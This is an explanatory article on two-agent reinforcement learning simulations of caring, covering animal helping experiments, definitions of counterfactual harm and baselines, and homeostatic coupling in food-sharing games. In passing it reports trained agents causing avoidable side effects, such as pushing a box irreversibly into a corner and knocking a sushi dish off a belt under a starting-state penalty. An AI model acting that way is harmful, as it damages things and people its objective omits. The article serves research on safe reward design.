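# Testing whether an artificial agent can learn to care for another agent: two-agent simulations

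## What these tests are and the ideas they use

Two-agent tests of care are small computer simulations in which one artificial agent can help or harm another, and researchers observe what the first agent learns to do. In the simplest case, one agent has food, the other is hungry, and on every turn the first either eats or passes a portion to the second. The agent with the food is the actor, the one being tested. The hungry agent is the partner, which may do nothing, follow a fixed script, or learn as well. If the actor learns to pass food when the partner needs it, psychologists would call its behaviour prosocial, meaning that it raises another's welfare, whatever the actor's reason for doing it.

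Researchers use such simple simulations because they control everything in them. They can remove a single motive from a simulated agent by changing a line of code and leave the rest in place, which nobody can do with a monkey. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, used such a simulation to look for the minimum an agent needs before it will feed another. They found that their agent shared food reliably only when its partner's need counted in its own reward. Results like this show biologists which ingredients are enough to produce sharing, although they cannot show that real animals use them. They also matter to designers of AI systems that will act among other agents. A designer cannot list in advance every way a robot might injure a bystander, and would like to know what kind of training makes the robot avoid even the injuries nobody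 listed.

The main mistake to avoid in this work is crediting an agent with learning something that its designers wrote into its reward. Distinguishing what the agent learned from what its designers built in requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the method most of these experiments use.

### Reinforcement learning in the food game

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent is the part of the program that makes choices, here the food-holder. Everything else, including the food and the partner, is its environment. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. If each of the two animals is either full or hungry, there are four states. An action is something the agent can do, here eating or passing. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always eat" is a policy, and so is "pass when the partner is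 hungry, otherwise eat".

An agent may perceive only part of the state. An actor that sees only its own energy can distinguish only two situations instead of four, so it cannot choose to give when its partner is hungry, whatever its reward.

The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and training pushes the agent to collect as much of it as possible. Designers choose how to calculate it. Suppose they give the actor 1 point for every turn on which it eats and nothing for a turn on which it passes. Since an action can pay off later, the agent has to reckon with future rewards as well as the next one. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward t turns away by γ raised to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

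r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a point that arrives ten turns from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today.

A value function gives, for each state, the discounted total reward an agent can expect from starting there and following a given policy. For an actor that always eats, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For one that alternates between eating and passing, the value is about 5.3 just before it eats and about 4.7 just before it passes. The value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows (10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10), so an agent can correct its estimates after each step instead of waiting for the end of the game. Many algorithms learn a separate value for each action, usually called a Q-value. If the actor plans to eat at every later step, eating now is worth 10 and passing now is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so passing once lowers its expected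 total by one point.

The partner's hunger does not affect this reward. An actor trained on it will learn to eat on every turn, whether or not it can see the partner starving. If the designer adds 2 points each time food reaches a hungry partner, passing food to that partner earns 2 points and eating earns 1, so the same algorithm will learn to pass. The actor learned for itself which action to take in each state, but the designer set the value of the partner's meal. An actor with the original selfish reward may also learn to pass, as an investment, if a well-fed partner later brings food back. Quite different rewards can therefore produce the same behaviour, and watching the actor feed its partner is not enough to tell which reward it was trained on.

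Many of the experiments take place in a grid world, a board of squares on which the agent mostly moves one square at a time. The board makes helping a burden for the actor, which may have to walk to the food, carry it back and go without eating in the meantime. The experimenter can lengthen the walk to see at what distance the actor stops helping.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning places two or more learning agents in the same environment. This is harder than training one agent because a learning partner's behavior keeps changing, so a policy that worked early in training can fail later. Two agents that learn together may also settle into routines that work only with each other. A passive partner avoids both problems, which is one reason the simplest food games have only one learner.

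### The animal experiments behind the designs

The food game copies an experiment with brown capuchin monkeys. de Waal (1997), in *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins*, put two adults in a test chamber with a mesh partition between them. One had cucumber for 20 minutes, then the other had apple for 20 minutes, and neither could reach the other's bowl. Food often passed through the mesh. de Waal (2000), in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, summarized 9,896 food interactions from that work. Active giving, in which the owner walks up and pushes food through to the other, made up only 0.3% of transfers. In the great majority of transfers, the two sat side by side while the one without food reached through for pieces that the owner was holding or had dropped. Owners turned away, pulled the food back or slapped the other monkey in 4% of interactions.

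The later study added control conditions. Some monkeys had apple with nobody in the next compartment. In other sessions, both members of a female pair had food at once. Either both had apple, or one had apple and the other had grapes, carrot or cabbage. Owners carried more large pieces to the mesh and left them there when they were alone than when a partner was present. Without the solitary control, an observer could easily have mistaken those pieces for gifts. But owners also sat by the mesh more when a partner with apple was there than when the compartment was empty, so they were not simply avoiding company. A partner with cabbage, the least popular food, collected apple from the owner at 13.6 times the rate of a partner with grapes. De Waal settled on the term "facilitated taking", meaning that the owner comes close and lets the other help itself.

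He also tested 16 pairs of females six times each, and found that the second monkey gave up more food in sessions where the first had done so. He explained this as a mirroring of attitudes, in which one monkey's tolerance makes the other more tolerant, without either keeping a mental tally of favours. The 0.3% is awkward for the simulations because a "pass" action makes sharing a deliberate transfer, which the monkeys hardly ever made.

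Rescue tests instead derive from a rat experiment, *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011). Once a day for 12 days, the experimenters put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a restrainer, a container whose door the free rat could tip open. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway, and the trial did not count as an opening. By the last days, 23 of the 30 free rats were opening the door within minutes, after needing about a week to learn how.

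Few rats became regular openers in the control conditions: 2 of 20 with an empty restrainer, 1 of 8 with a toy rat inside it, and 2 of 12 with an empty restrainer and a free cagemate behind a perforated screen. So neither the door nor the mere presence of another rat explains the result.

Two follow-up experiments examined what the free rat might gain by opening the door. In one, the trapped rat could leave only into a separate arena, so opening the door brought no contact. Nine rats were tested with a cagemate inside the restrainer and with the restrainer empty, in both orders and for about four weeks each time. They kept opening the door for the cagemate but eventually stopped opening the empty restrainer. In the other experiment, the free rat faced two restrainers, one holding the cagemate and one holding five chocolate chips. It opened both about equally fast, and in 52% of trials the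 freed companion got some of the chocolate. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues favoured empathy as the motive but concluded only that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

Researchers continue to disagree over whether rats open the door out of empathy or for social contact, as Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) describe in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*. The separate arena is evidence against social contact as the motive, but weaker evidence than it seems, because its nine rats had already spent 12 days in the original set-up, where opening the door did bring contact. Habit can also keep the behaviour going. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that after a series of trials with a companion inside the box, rats went on opening it when it was empty. Blystad and colleagues trained their rats to open the door before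 any cagemate was behind it, and the rats still opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than when nothing was there. The companion clearly makes a difference, but it is still unclear whether the rat wants to relieve its companion's distress or to have its company.

A more basic objection is that the trapped animal may not be distressed. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) gave hamsters an open tube, and the animals tended to stay near it or inside it. The experimenters then locked each hamster in the tube for 15 minutes, over four sessions. The hamsters still spent more time near the tube than chance would predict, and they continued to enter it. If confinement does not bother the trapped animal, opening the door does not relieve any distress. However, the rats in the 2011 experiment gave alarm calls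 in about 15% of the sound samples with a trapped cagemate and 3–5% of those with an empty or toy-filled restrainer, and nearly all the first day's calls came from the trapped rat. Hamsters are also a different species. Still, the rat experiment assumes that the experimenter knows when the other animal is badly off. In a simulation, the designer decides this by assigning a number to the partner's welfare.

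For harm, the model is a lever. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, trained rats to press either of two levers for one sucrose pellet, one lever needing about twice the force of the other. They recorded which lever each rat preferred. For the next three days, pressing that lever also gave a one-second footshock to a second rat in the adjoining compartment. The measure was a switching index,

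SI = (S_baseline − S_shock) / (S_baseline + S_shock),

where S is the share of presses on the preferred lever before and after it began to deliver shocks. A rat that goes from 70% to 30% scores 0.4, and one that abandons the lever altogether scores 1.

As a group, the 24 actors in the main condition moved away from the harmful lever, but only nine individual rats did so by more than chance would explain. Those nine cut their use of it by 25% to 80%. In one control, 14 rats pressed levers that never shocked anyone, and one rat switched. In the other, each of eight actors sat beside a rat that received the same sequence of shocks as the victim of one of the eight strongest switchers, but at moments unrelated to the actor's own presses. None of the eight switched. Victims in this control and in the main condition showed similar distress, so distress alone did not change the actors' choices;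 it had to follow from what the actor did.

The aversion had limits. Rats switched from a harmful lever that gave two pellets to a harmless one that gave one, but when the harmful lever gave three, the group did not switch. A group of 14 rats that had never been shocked did not switch either, whereas every actor in the main condition had received four shocks before the test. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues say their data do not show altruism. A selfish motive is enough to explain the results. The victim's reactions may remind the actor of its own shocks or make it fear for its own safety, and the actor may switch levers to escape that unpleasant state.

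### Where the simulations come from

The two-agent tests draw on three lines of research. AI safety contributes side-effect tests in grid worlds, which check what an agent damages on the way to its goal. Artificial life contributes homeostatic agents, whose reward depends on keeping internal quantities such as energy near a preferred level, as a body does with its temperature. Game theory contributes social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The Melting Pot suite later collected many of these dilemmas as games for learning agents.

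A well-known starting point for the side-effect tests is AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments that DeepMind released in November 2017. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain that each environment has two scores. The agent trains on a reward function, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures whether it reaches the goal safely, as the designers want. In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a few more steps and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, and two leading learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow DQN, both learned to push the box into the corner. Leike and colleagues found this unsurprising, because neither algorithm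 was designed to avoid side effects. The box has no welfare to lose, so the environment tests caution about irreversible change and cannot test care for another agent. But experimenters can use the same two-score design directly in worlds where the obstacle is a partner that can starve or be injured.

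## Deciding what counts as help, harm and care

To run the two-score test with a partner in place of the box, the designer needs a number for how well the partner is doing, called the welfare variable. The designer also has to decide what to compare it with, because a partner can finish the game hungry without anyone having harmed it. The same behaviour can count as help or harm depending on these two choices, so the designer has to make them before anyone writes code.

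### Putting a number on the partner's welfare

In a food game, the obvious measure of a partner's welfare is its energy. Energy changes during the game, so an experimenter can see the effect of a meal soon after the actor passes it. In the game that Yoshida and Man built, each agent's energy is either high or low, and once low it stays low until the agent eats. This scale cannot distinguish a partner that has just become hungry from one that has been hungry for a long time. A finer scale could, but it would still measure only how well fed the partner is, so a well-fed partner would score the same whether it was free to roam or locked in a corner.

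Survival time accounts for death, the most serious loss, but it is a crude measure. An actor that keeps its partner on the edge of starvation for a thousand steps scores as well as one that keeps it full for the same time. Yoshida and Man measured performance by how long both agents stayed alive, so a low score does not show which of the two died.

If the partner is itself a trained agent, the experimenter can use its reward to measure help and harm. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, judged their helpers by how well the agent they were helping did at its own task. But a reward reflects what the designer wants the partner to do, which may have little to do with the partner's condition. A partner rewarded only for reaching an apple loses no reward when the actor injures it, unless the injury slows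 it down. This measure also can't be used with a passive partner, which has no reward.

Help can be measured by the number of options open to the partner when nobody knows what the partner wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues counted the states the partner could reach within a fixed number of steps, and trained the helper to keep that number high. But in one of their grids, the partner's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, where the partner would have fewer options than outside. A helper that looked only a short way ahead could learn to stand in the entrance and keep the partner out. A helper that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to the future stayed out of the way.

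Counting reachable states also ignores whether the partner gets to them by its own efforts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. The paper defines empowerment as the mutual information between the agent's next few actions and the state that follows them, or how much knowing the actions helps predict that state. A partner choosing at random among four moves has 2 bits of empowerment if each move leads to a different square, and zero if all four leave it on the same square.

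Yang and colleagues placed three agents in each grid: an assistant, a user and a bystander. They trained the assistant only to raise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. If the researchers had tracked only the user, they would have counted these as cases of help. Empowerment is also an incomplete measure, because a partner that receives a meal every turn, whatever it does, never goes hungry but has no influence over its food.

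### Harm compared with what?

Suppose the partner starts with 10 units of energy on a scale of 0 to 20 and loses 1 unit per step in a five-step game. A berry worth 3 units lies in its path, and the partner will eat it unless the actor takes it first. The actor stands in a doorway for the whole game, blocking a melon worth 6 units that the partner would otherwise also reach. From the doorway, the actor can ignore the partner, feed it a ration worth 4 units, take the berry, or strike the partner, which removes 6 units of its energy.

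The partner ends with 10 − 5 + 3 = 8 units if the actor ignores it. If the actor were absent, the partner would also get the melon and end with 14. If the actor is the partner's keeper, whose job is to hand over the ration, the partner can expect to end with 12. Each of these numbers can serve as the baseline.

| What the actor does | Partner's final energy | Compared with doing nothing (8) | Compared with being absent (14) | Compared with the keeper's duty (12) |
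|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds it | 12 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 8 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Takes the berry | 5 | −3 | −9 | −7 |
| Strikes it | 2 | −6 | −12 | −10 |

Depending on the baseline, feeding the partner is a benefit of 4, a harm of 2, or neither. It is a harm when compared with the actor being absent, because the actor's body deprives the partner of a melon and the ration does not make up for it. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to put a robot in the building at all, though it seems unfair to an actor that did not choose where to stand. Comparing with the actor doing nothing suits an actor that owes the partner nothing, but it is far too lenient for a keeper, who can starve an animal by doing nothing.

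All three baselines rank the four actions in the same order, so whichever baseline the designer picks, an actor whose reward is the plain difference will learn to feed. The choice of baseline affects training when the designer penalises harm but doesn't reward help. If harm is measured against doing nothing, feeding and ignoring both avoid the penalty, so the actor has no reason to feed. It does have a reason if harm is measured against the keeper's duty, because then only feeding avoids the penalty.

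If we compare the partner with its own starting level of 10, an actor that does nothing counts as having harmed it by 2 units, even though the partner only burned energy. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes simulated worlds for studying side effects, likewise objects that starting-state baselines count every natural change as the agent's doing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a grid that shows the damage such a baseline can do. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly with or without touching the dish. When they penalised the agent for departures from the starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, it learned to knock the dish off the belt.

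The idle baseline has a different weakness if the comparison runs from the start of the game. An actor could feed its partner and then steal the berry, leaving the partner with 9 units. That is still 1 more than if the actor had done nothing all game, so the theft does not count as harm. It would count under a version of the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues call stepwise inaction, which compares each action with what would have happened if the actor had skipped only that action. The partner then loses 3 units to the theft, whatever the actor gave it earlier. Since the theft does not affect the partner until it reaches the place where the berry was, the experimenter has to run the game forward with and without the theft, keeping the actor idle from then on in both, and compare the results.

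Even so, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe, whether the agent is assumed to be idle from the start or only at the latest step. Chance adds another difficulty. If the partner wanders at random, it may find the berry in one idle run and miss it in another, so a single run shows only one possible outcome. *SafeLife 1.0* deals with this by sampling many outcomes with the agent acting and many with it idle, then comparing the two distributions.

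### A definition of counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparison into a formula. Harm is the amount by which someone would have been better off if the agent had taken some default action instead. In slightly simplified notation, if the actor takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

where U is the partner's welfare, y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P is its probability given everything that actually happened. The sum runs over all such outcomes. When nothing is left to chance, as in the doorway game, the harm is just the size of any negative number in the table. Benefit has the same formula with the two welfare terms swapped.

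The separate formulas for harm and benefit matter when outcomes depend on chance. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either. But one in ten patients given the second treatment dies when they would have lived untreated, and the first treatment causes no such deaths. The first treatment therefore has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, and they prove that this difference always equals the change in expected welfare.

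With real patients, nobody can observe who would have lived without treatment, and estimating this requires a causal model of the disease. This is much easier in a simulation, because the experimenter can replay the same game with the same random draws and change only the actor's move.

The formula leaves the choice of default action to the person using it. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If Alice is just an acquaintance, the default is to give nothing, and she has not harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and she has harmed him. Richens and colleagues also consider a robber whose victim would otherwise have lost the same clubs to a second robber a moment later. A simple comparison of outcomes shows no harm, because the victim ends up without clubs either way. To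 count the harm that the first robber did directly, the researchers hold the second robber's behaviour fixed at what it actually was. A designer faces the same problem if another animal would have eaten the berry that the actor took.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that, on this definition, an agent that performs the default action can never do harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to prescribe the standard medicine, which the doctor did, so the formula gives zero harm. The same problem can arise in the doorway game. Suppose the keeper hands over its ration as usual, but the food has spoiled and takes 5 units from the partner instead of adding 4, leaving it with 3. The harm is zero if the default is the keeper's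 duty to hand over the ration, and 5 if the default is to do nothing.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that an action is trivially not harmful compared with itself. Anyone who wants to know whether the medicine hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but it means that no single baseline suits every question. For example, an experimenter who scores a keeper only against its duty will never detect the spoiled rations.

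Beckers and colleagues prefer to set a default level of welfare, and say an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than they would have been under some alternative. With the level at 8, the spoiled ration, the theft and the blow count as harm, but ignoring the partner does not. With the level at 12, ignoring it is harmful too. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about where to put the level. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Whether the designer chooses an action or a level, they still have to decide what the partner is entitled to.

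### What help costs the actor

The table leaves out what the actor gives up. If it loses nothing by passing the ration, an actor with no concern for its partner is indifferent between passing and not passing, so it may pass by chance or because of how the program breaks ties. Refusing to help when it would lose nothing is more revealing, since an actor that understands the situation and cares even slightly would help.

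Suppose the actor's reward is its own gain plus w times the partner's gain, where the coupling weight w is how much the partner counts relative to the actor itself. If helping reduces the actor's gain by c and increases the partner's by b, it is worthwhile when w × b is greater than c. When c is zero, any positive w is enough. If the ration is worth 4 to the partner and the actor hands it over at a loss of 1, w must be at least 0.25. If the same actor stops helping when the loss reaches 3, w is no more than 0.75. An experimenter can therefore measure how much the partner's welfare counts by increasing the loss until the actor stops helping. The rats in the lever experiment faced a similar test when the harmful lever gave extra pellets.

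Helping has to leave the agent worse off over the whole game, even after any later repayment by the partner. A refusal to help when the loss would be large does not prove indifference. According to the summary of his view in Scanlan (2024), *Empathy*, C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist known for his experiments on altruism in people, holds that whether someone acts on an altruistic motive depends on how strong the motive is and what they would give up by helping.

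### Three things called altruism

Biologists define altruism by its consequences, whatever the organism intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism is altruistic when it raises others' expected number of offspring and lowers its own. Hamilton's rule says natural selection favours such behaviour when r × b > c, where r is the genetic relatedness of the two animals, b is the recipient's gain in expected offspring and c is the actor's loss. Selection therefore favours helping a sister, with an r of 0.5, if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. The rule has the same form as the condition for the actor above, with relatedness in place of w. But agents in a food game usually have no offspring, and the biological term applies literally only to simulations in which agents reproduce.

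Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define psychological altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit another person. By this definition, a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs is altruistic only if she acts for their sake. Batson and Shaw's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy for someone in need produces altruistic motivation. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) calls this kind of empathy empathic concern, an "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need".

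A person may also help in order to feel better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retell a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who gave money to a beggar. When asked why, he said that the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it. Psychologists call this aversive-arousal reduction. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists it with two other selfish explanations of empathic helping, avoiding punishment and gaining rewards. Supporters of the empathy-altruism hypothesis accept that helpers usually get all three benefits, but argue that these are side effects and that the helper's ultimate goal is to end the other person's need. One way to separate that goal from the wish to relieve one's own distress is to offer the helper an easy escape from the sight of the suffering. Batson and Shaw consider the experimental support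 for their hypothesis impressive, though other researchers have criticised it in detail.

To apply this distinction to a trained agent, it is more useful to ask what its reward depends on than whether it seeks reward. Training pushes every such agent towards higher reward, so if "more reward for itself" counted as the ultimate goal, none could be altruistic. If the reward depends on the partner's actual energy, the actor can raise it only by getting the partner fed. But if the reward depends on what the actor sees of the partner, looking away works just as well, and the actor is in the position that Hobbes described.

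### What the agent might have learned

When researchers report that an agent "learned to care", the designer may have built in the concern, so that the agent learned only how to act on it. Yoshida and Man built it in through homeostatic coupling, which makes the partner's need part of the actor's own. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same game, explains that a simple analysis of the rules predicts that a food-holder motivated only by its own energy needs won't share. If the actor feeds its partner with the coupling added, the experimenter can conclude that this kind of concern is enough to produce feeding in that world, and that the algorithm can discover how.

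An agent could also learn to read its partner's need. In Yoshida and Man's game, the program gives some actors the partner's energy level directly. An actor that had to work it out from the partner's slow movements or cries would have learned to recognise hunger. That would still not be evidence of concern, since a thief can use the same skill to tell when a victim is too weak to resist. Yoshida and Man's results clearly separate recognition from concern, because actors that observed the partner's state without sharing its need did not keep both agents alive for long.

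A much stronger claim is that the concern itself arose through learning or evolution. To test for evolution, a designer could let w vary between agents, start it near zero, and let agents that survive leave copies. If w rose over the generations without any reward for helping, selection in that world would have favoured concern, although the designer would still have chosen the world and made w able to evolve. To test for learning, the designer could train an actor with partners that return the favour when well fed, then stop them from doing so. If the actor keeps learning from its selfish reward, it will eventually stop giving, because giving now only lowers that reward. If the designer freezes its policy and it keeps giving, it may have acquired something like concern, or it may have a habit that no longer benefits it. Giving in unfamiliar situations, at a loss to itself and with no prospect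 of anything in return, would be better evidence of concern, though an overgeneralised habit could also produce it.

Finally, a pretrained model may already have concern for its partner before the simulation starts. A language model put in charge of the food might feed its partner on the first turn, before it has received any reward. It can't have learned to do this from the game, so the experimenter can conclude only that the model already tends to help in situations described this way. It may have picked up the tendency from human writing or from its developer's later training, or it may simply have recognised the kind of story in which the character with the food is supposed to share.

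## Building a world where one agent can feed another

A network with random initial weights starts training with no concern for its partner. If it ends up feeding the partner, that behavior must come from the rules of the world, the reward or the learning. Yoshida and Man's food game is small enough that a reader can check much of this by hand.

The game reduces the capuchin experiment to two actions. On every turn the actor, called the Possessor, chooses EAT or PASS, and the food never runs out. EAT sets the actor's own energy to high, and PASS sets the partner's to high. An agent with high energy that gets no food on a turn drops to low with probability 0.1, then stays low until it gets food. The partner has no actions. If either agent stays low for ten turns in a row, the game ends and starts again. Otherwise it runs for up to 2,000 turns. A partner that starts with high energy and never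 gets food lasts about 20 turns on average, ten before its energy drops and ten after.

### Reward as the reduction of a drive

The actor's reward comes from homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of animal motivation that Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out mathematically. The drive D is a number that grows as the agent's internal state moves away from its preferred level, called the set point, and the reward for any event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

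r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for energy is 0 and the drive is the square of the distance from it. A portion of food that raises a very hungry agent from −0.5 to −0.4 cuts its drive from 0.25 to 0.16, for a reward of 0.09. The same portion earns an agent at −0.2 only 0.03. For an agent at 0, it increases the drive, so the reward is −0.01. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that food becomes a punishment for an animal that has had enough. The squared drive produces both effects, so the designer doesn't need separate rules for hunger and fullness.

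An agent with this reward can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal each day. After eight days, the drop in temperature had mostly disappeared, and when the signal came without ethanol, the animals became warmer than normal. A simulated agent rewarded only for reducing its drive learned the same response and began to warm itself when the signal appeared.

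Rewards of this kind have an odd property. If the agent gives all future rewards equal weight, they cancel in pairs, (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + …, and only the first drive minus the last remains. Such an agent would be indifferent between staying comfortable all week and starving until a large meal on Sunday. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting removes this indifference. For any path that ends at the set point,

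total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

so the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest. With γ at 0.99, the value Yoshida and Man use, each unit of drive left at the end of a turn costs the agent 0.01 before further discounting.

That small loss is the agent's only reason to stay near the set point. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out the general result for rewards that are differences in some quantity. If the later term is multiplied by the discount factor, as in D(before) − γD(after), the discounted rewards over a game add up to one term for the first state and one for the last. In an endless game the last-state term shrinks to zero, and all policies become equally good.

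Keramati and Gutkin apply their theory only to rewards that correspond to a quantity in the body, and leave social rewards as a challenge for later work. Yoshida and Man address it by adding the partner's drive to the actor's.

### When one turn of hunger is worth another

In the EAT/PASS game, the drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man give high energy a desirability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05, which makes the drive about 0.05 for a full agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. They then define the coupled drive as

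D = D_self + w · D_partner,

with the coupling weight w set to 0.5.

The actor was trained under four conditions. In the first, it has no access to the partner's energy and there is no coupling. In the cognitive condition, the actor observes the partner's energy, but its reward depends only on its own energy. In the affective condition, the coupling is present, but the actor doesn't observe the partner's energy separately. The full condition has both the observation and the coupling.

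We can work out when the actor should pass food rather than eat it by looking one turn ahead. The difference in drive between a hungry agent and a full one is the same for both agents, so we use it as the unit. If the actor is full and the partner is hungry, eating leaves the partner hungry, which adds w to the coupled drive. Passing feeds the partner but leaves the actor with a 0.1 chance of going hungry. Passing is therefore better when w is above 0.1. The same calculation applies to the other three situations.

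| Actor | Partner | Expected added drive after EAT | Expected added drive after PASS | PASS is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Hungry | w | 0.1 | w > 0.1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | w | 1 | w > 1 |
| Full | Full | 0.1w | 0.1 | w > 1 |
| Hungry | Full | 0.1w | 1 | w > 10 |

When w is 0.5, an actor that sees both energy levels should feed itself first and pass food to the partner only when the actor is full and the partner is hungry. When w is 0, it should never pass food, which agrees with Yoshida and Man's analysis of the selfish actor.

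An actor that looks further ahead needs much less coupling. Passing food once gives it a 0.1 chance of going hungry for a single turn, since it can eat on the next, and keeps the partner full for about ten turns. If the alternative is never feeding the partner, passing is worthwhile once w is above roughly 0.01. When both are hungry, looking ahead doesn't change who should eat first, because whoever waits can eat on the next turn. The actor should still feed the partner first only if w exceeds 1. The same game can therefore have very different thresholds for feeding the partner eventually and for feeding it first.

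The trained actors' behavior was consistent with this arithmetic. In 20 runs of each condition, only the coupled actors kept both agents alive for long, and the others rarely passed food.

The actor shared differently in the two coupled conditions. In the full condition, it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. In the affective condition, it passed food very often, and Yoshida and Man suggest that it had learned to oversupply a partner whose hunger it could not see. Their explanation is plausible. An actor that looked one turn ahead with w at 0.5, and knew only how long ago it last passed food, would pass it every third turn, although the partner would be hungry only 19% of those times. An actor that saw the partner's energy could keep the partner fed by passing food about once every eleven turns.

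### Carrying food across a grid

In the second game, the actor has to carry food to its partner before passing it, whereas passing took a single action in the first. Yoshida and Man put the actor on a row of five cells, with food at the right end and the partner fixed at the left. The actor can move left or right, pick up food, eat what it carries, or pass it on when it reaches the partner. Energy is now a continuous number. Each agent loses 0.003 per step and gains 0.1 from a portion. The game ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so overfeeding can end it as well as starvation.

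The drive is the square of the energy level, so a meal reduces it more when the eater is hungrier. In the example above, a portion reduced the drive of an agent at −0.5 by 0.09 and that of an agent at −0.2 by 0.03. If the partner is the hungrier one, giving it the portion is better than eating it once w exceeds 0.03/0.09, or a third, ignoring the walk. The required w falls further as the partner gets hungrier while the actor stays fed.

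The actor has enough time and food to keep both agents fed. A delivery takes ten actions (one to pick up the food, four steps left, one to pass it, four steps back), and the actor needs two to feed itself when it is beside the food. Each agent uses three portions' worth of energy in 100 steps. Three deliveries and three meals for the actor take 36 actions, which leaves 64 steps to spare. An actor that lets its partner starve therefore lacks the motive or the skill to feed it.

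In the third world, both agents move around a continuous two-dimensional field and can collect, eat and pass food. They lose 0.001 energy per step. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring food. While both can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. The other then has about 300 steps to bring food before the disabled agent reaches −1 and the game ends. In the 2024 version, which Yoshida and Man presented at a NeurIPS workshop, a portion of food restored 0.3 energy, enough to bring an agent near −1 back to about −0.7. The 2025 version cut this to 0.1, so an agent at −0.9 needs more than one portion before it can move.

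In both larger worlds, as in the small game, games stayed short unless the actor's drive included the partner's. In one recorded sequence from the field, an agent collects a pellet and carries it back to its immobilised partner, which then starts moving again.

None of the selfish, uncoupled agents learned to help its partner, even though a partner that survived could rescue it later. The discount factor gave them little incentive to. An agent's next accident is on average 2,000 steps away, and averaged over when it might happen, a γ of 0.99 reduces the value of being rescued then to about 5% of its value today. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether more patient selfish agents would learn to rescue each other. The two agents also shared one network and pooled their experience, so each was always learning with a copy of itself.

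### Reading hunger from an expression

The program gave each coupled actor its partner's exact energy, which no animal can see. In their 2025 paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man made the actor infer it. A fixed network with random weights turns each agent's energy into five numbers, which represent a facial expression and which both agents can observe. Both agents have the same network, as if they belonged to one species.

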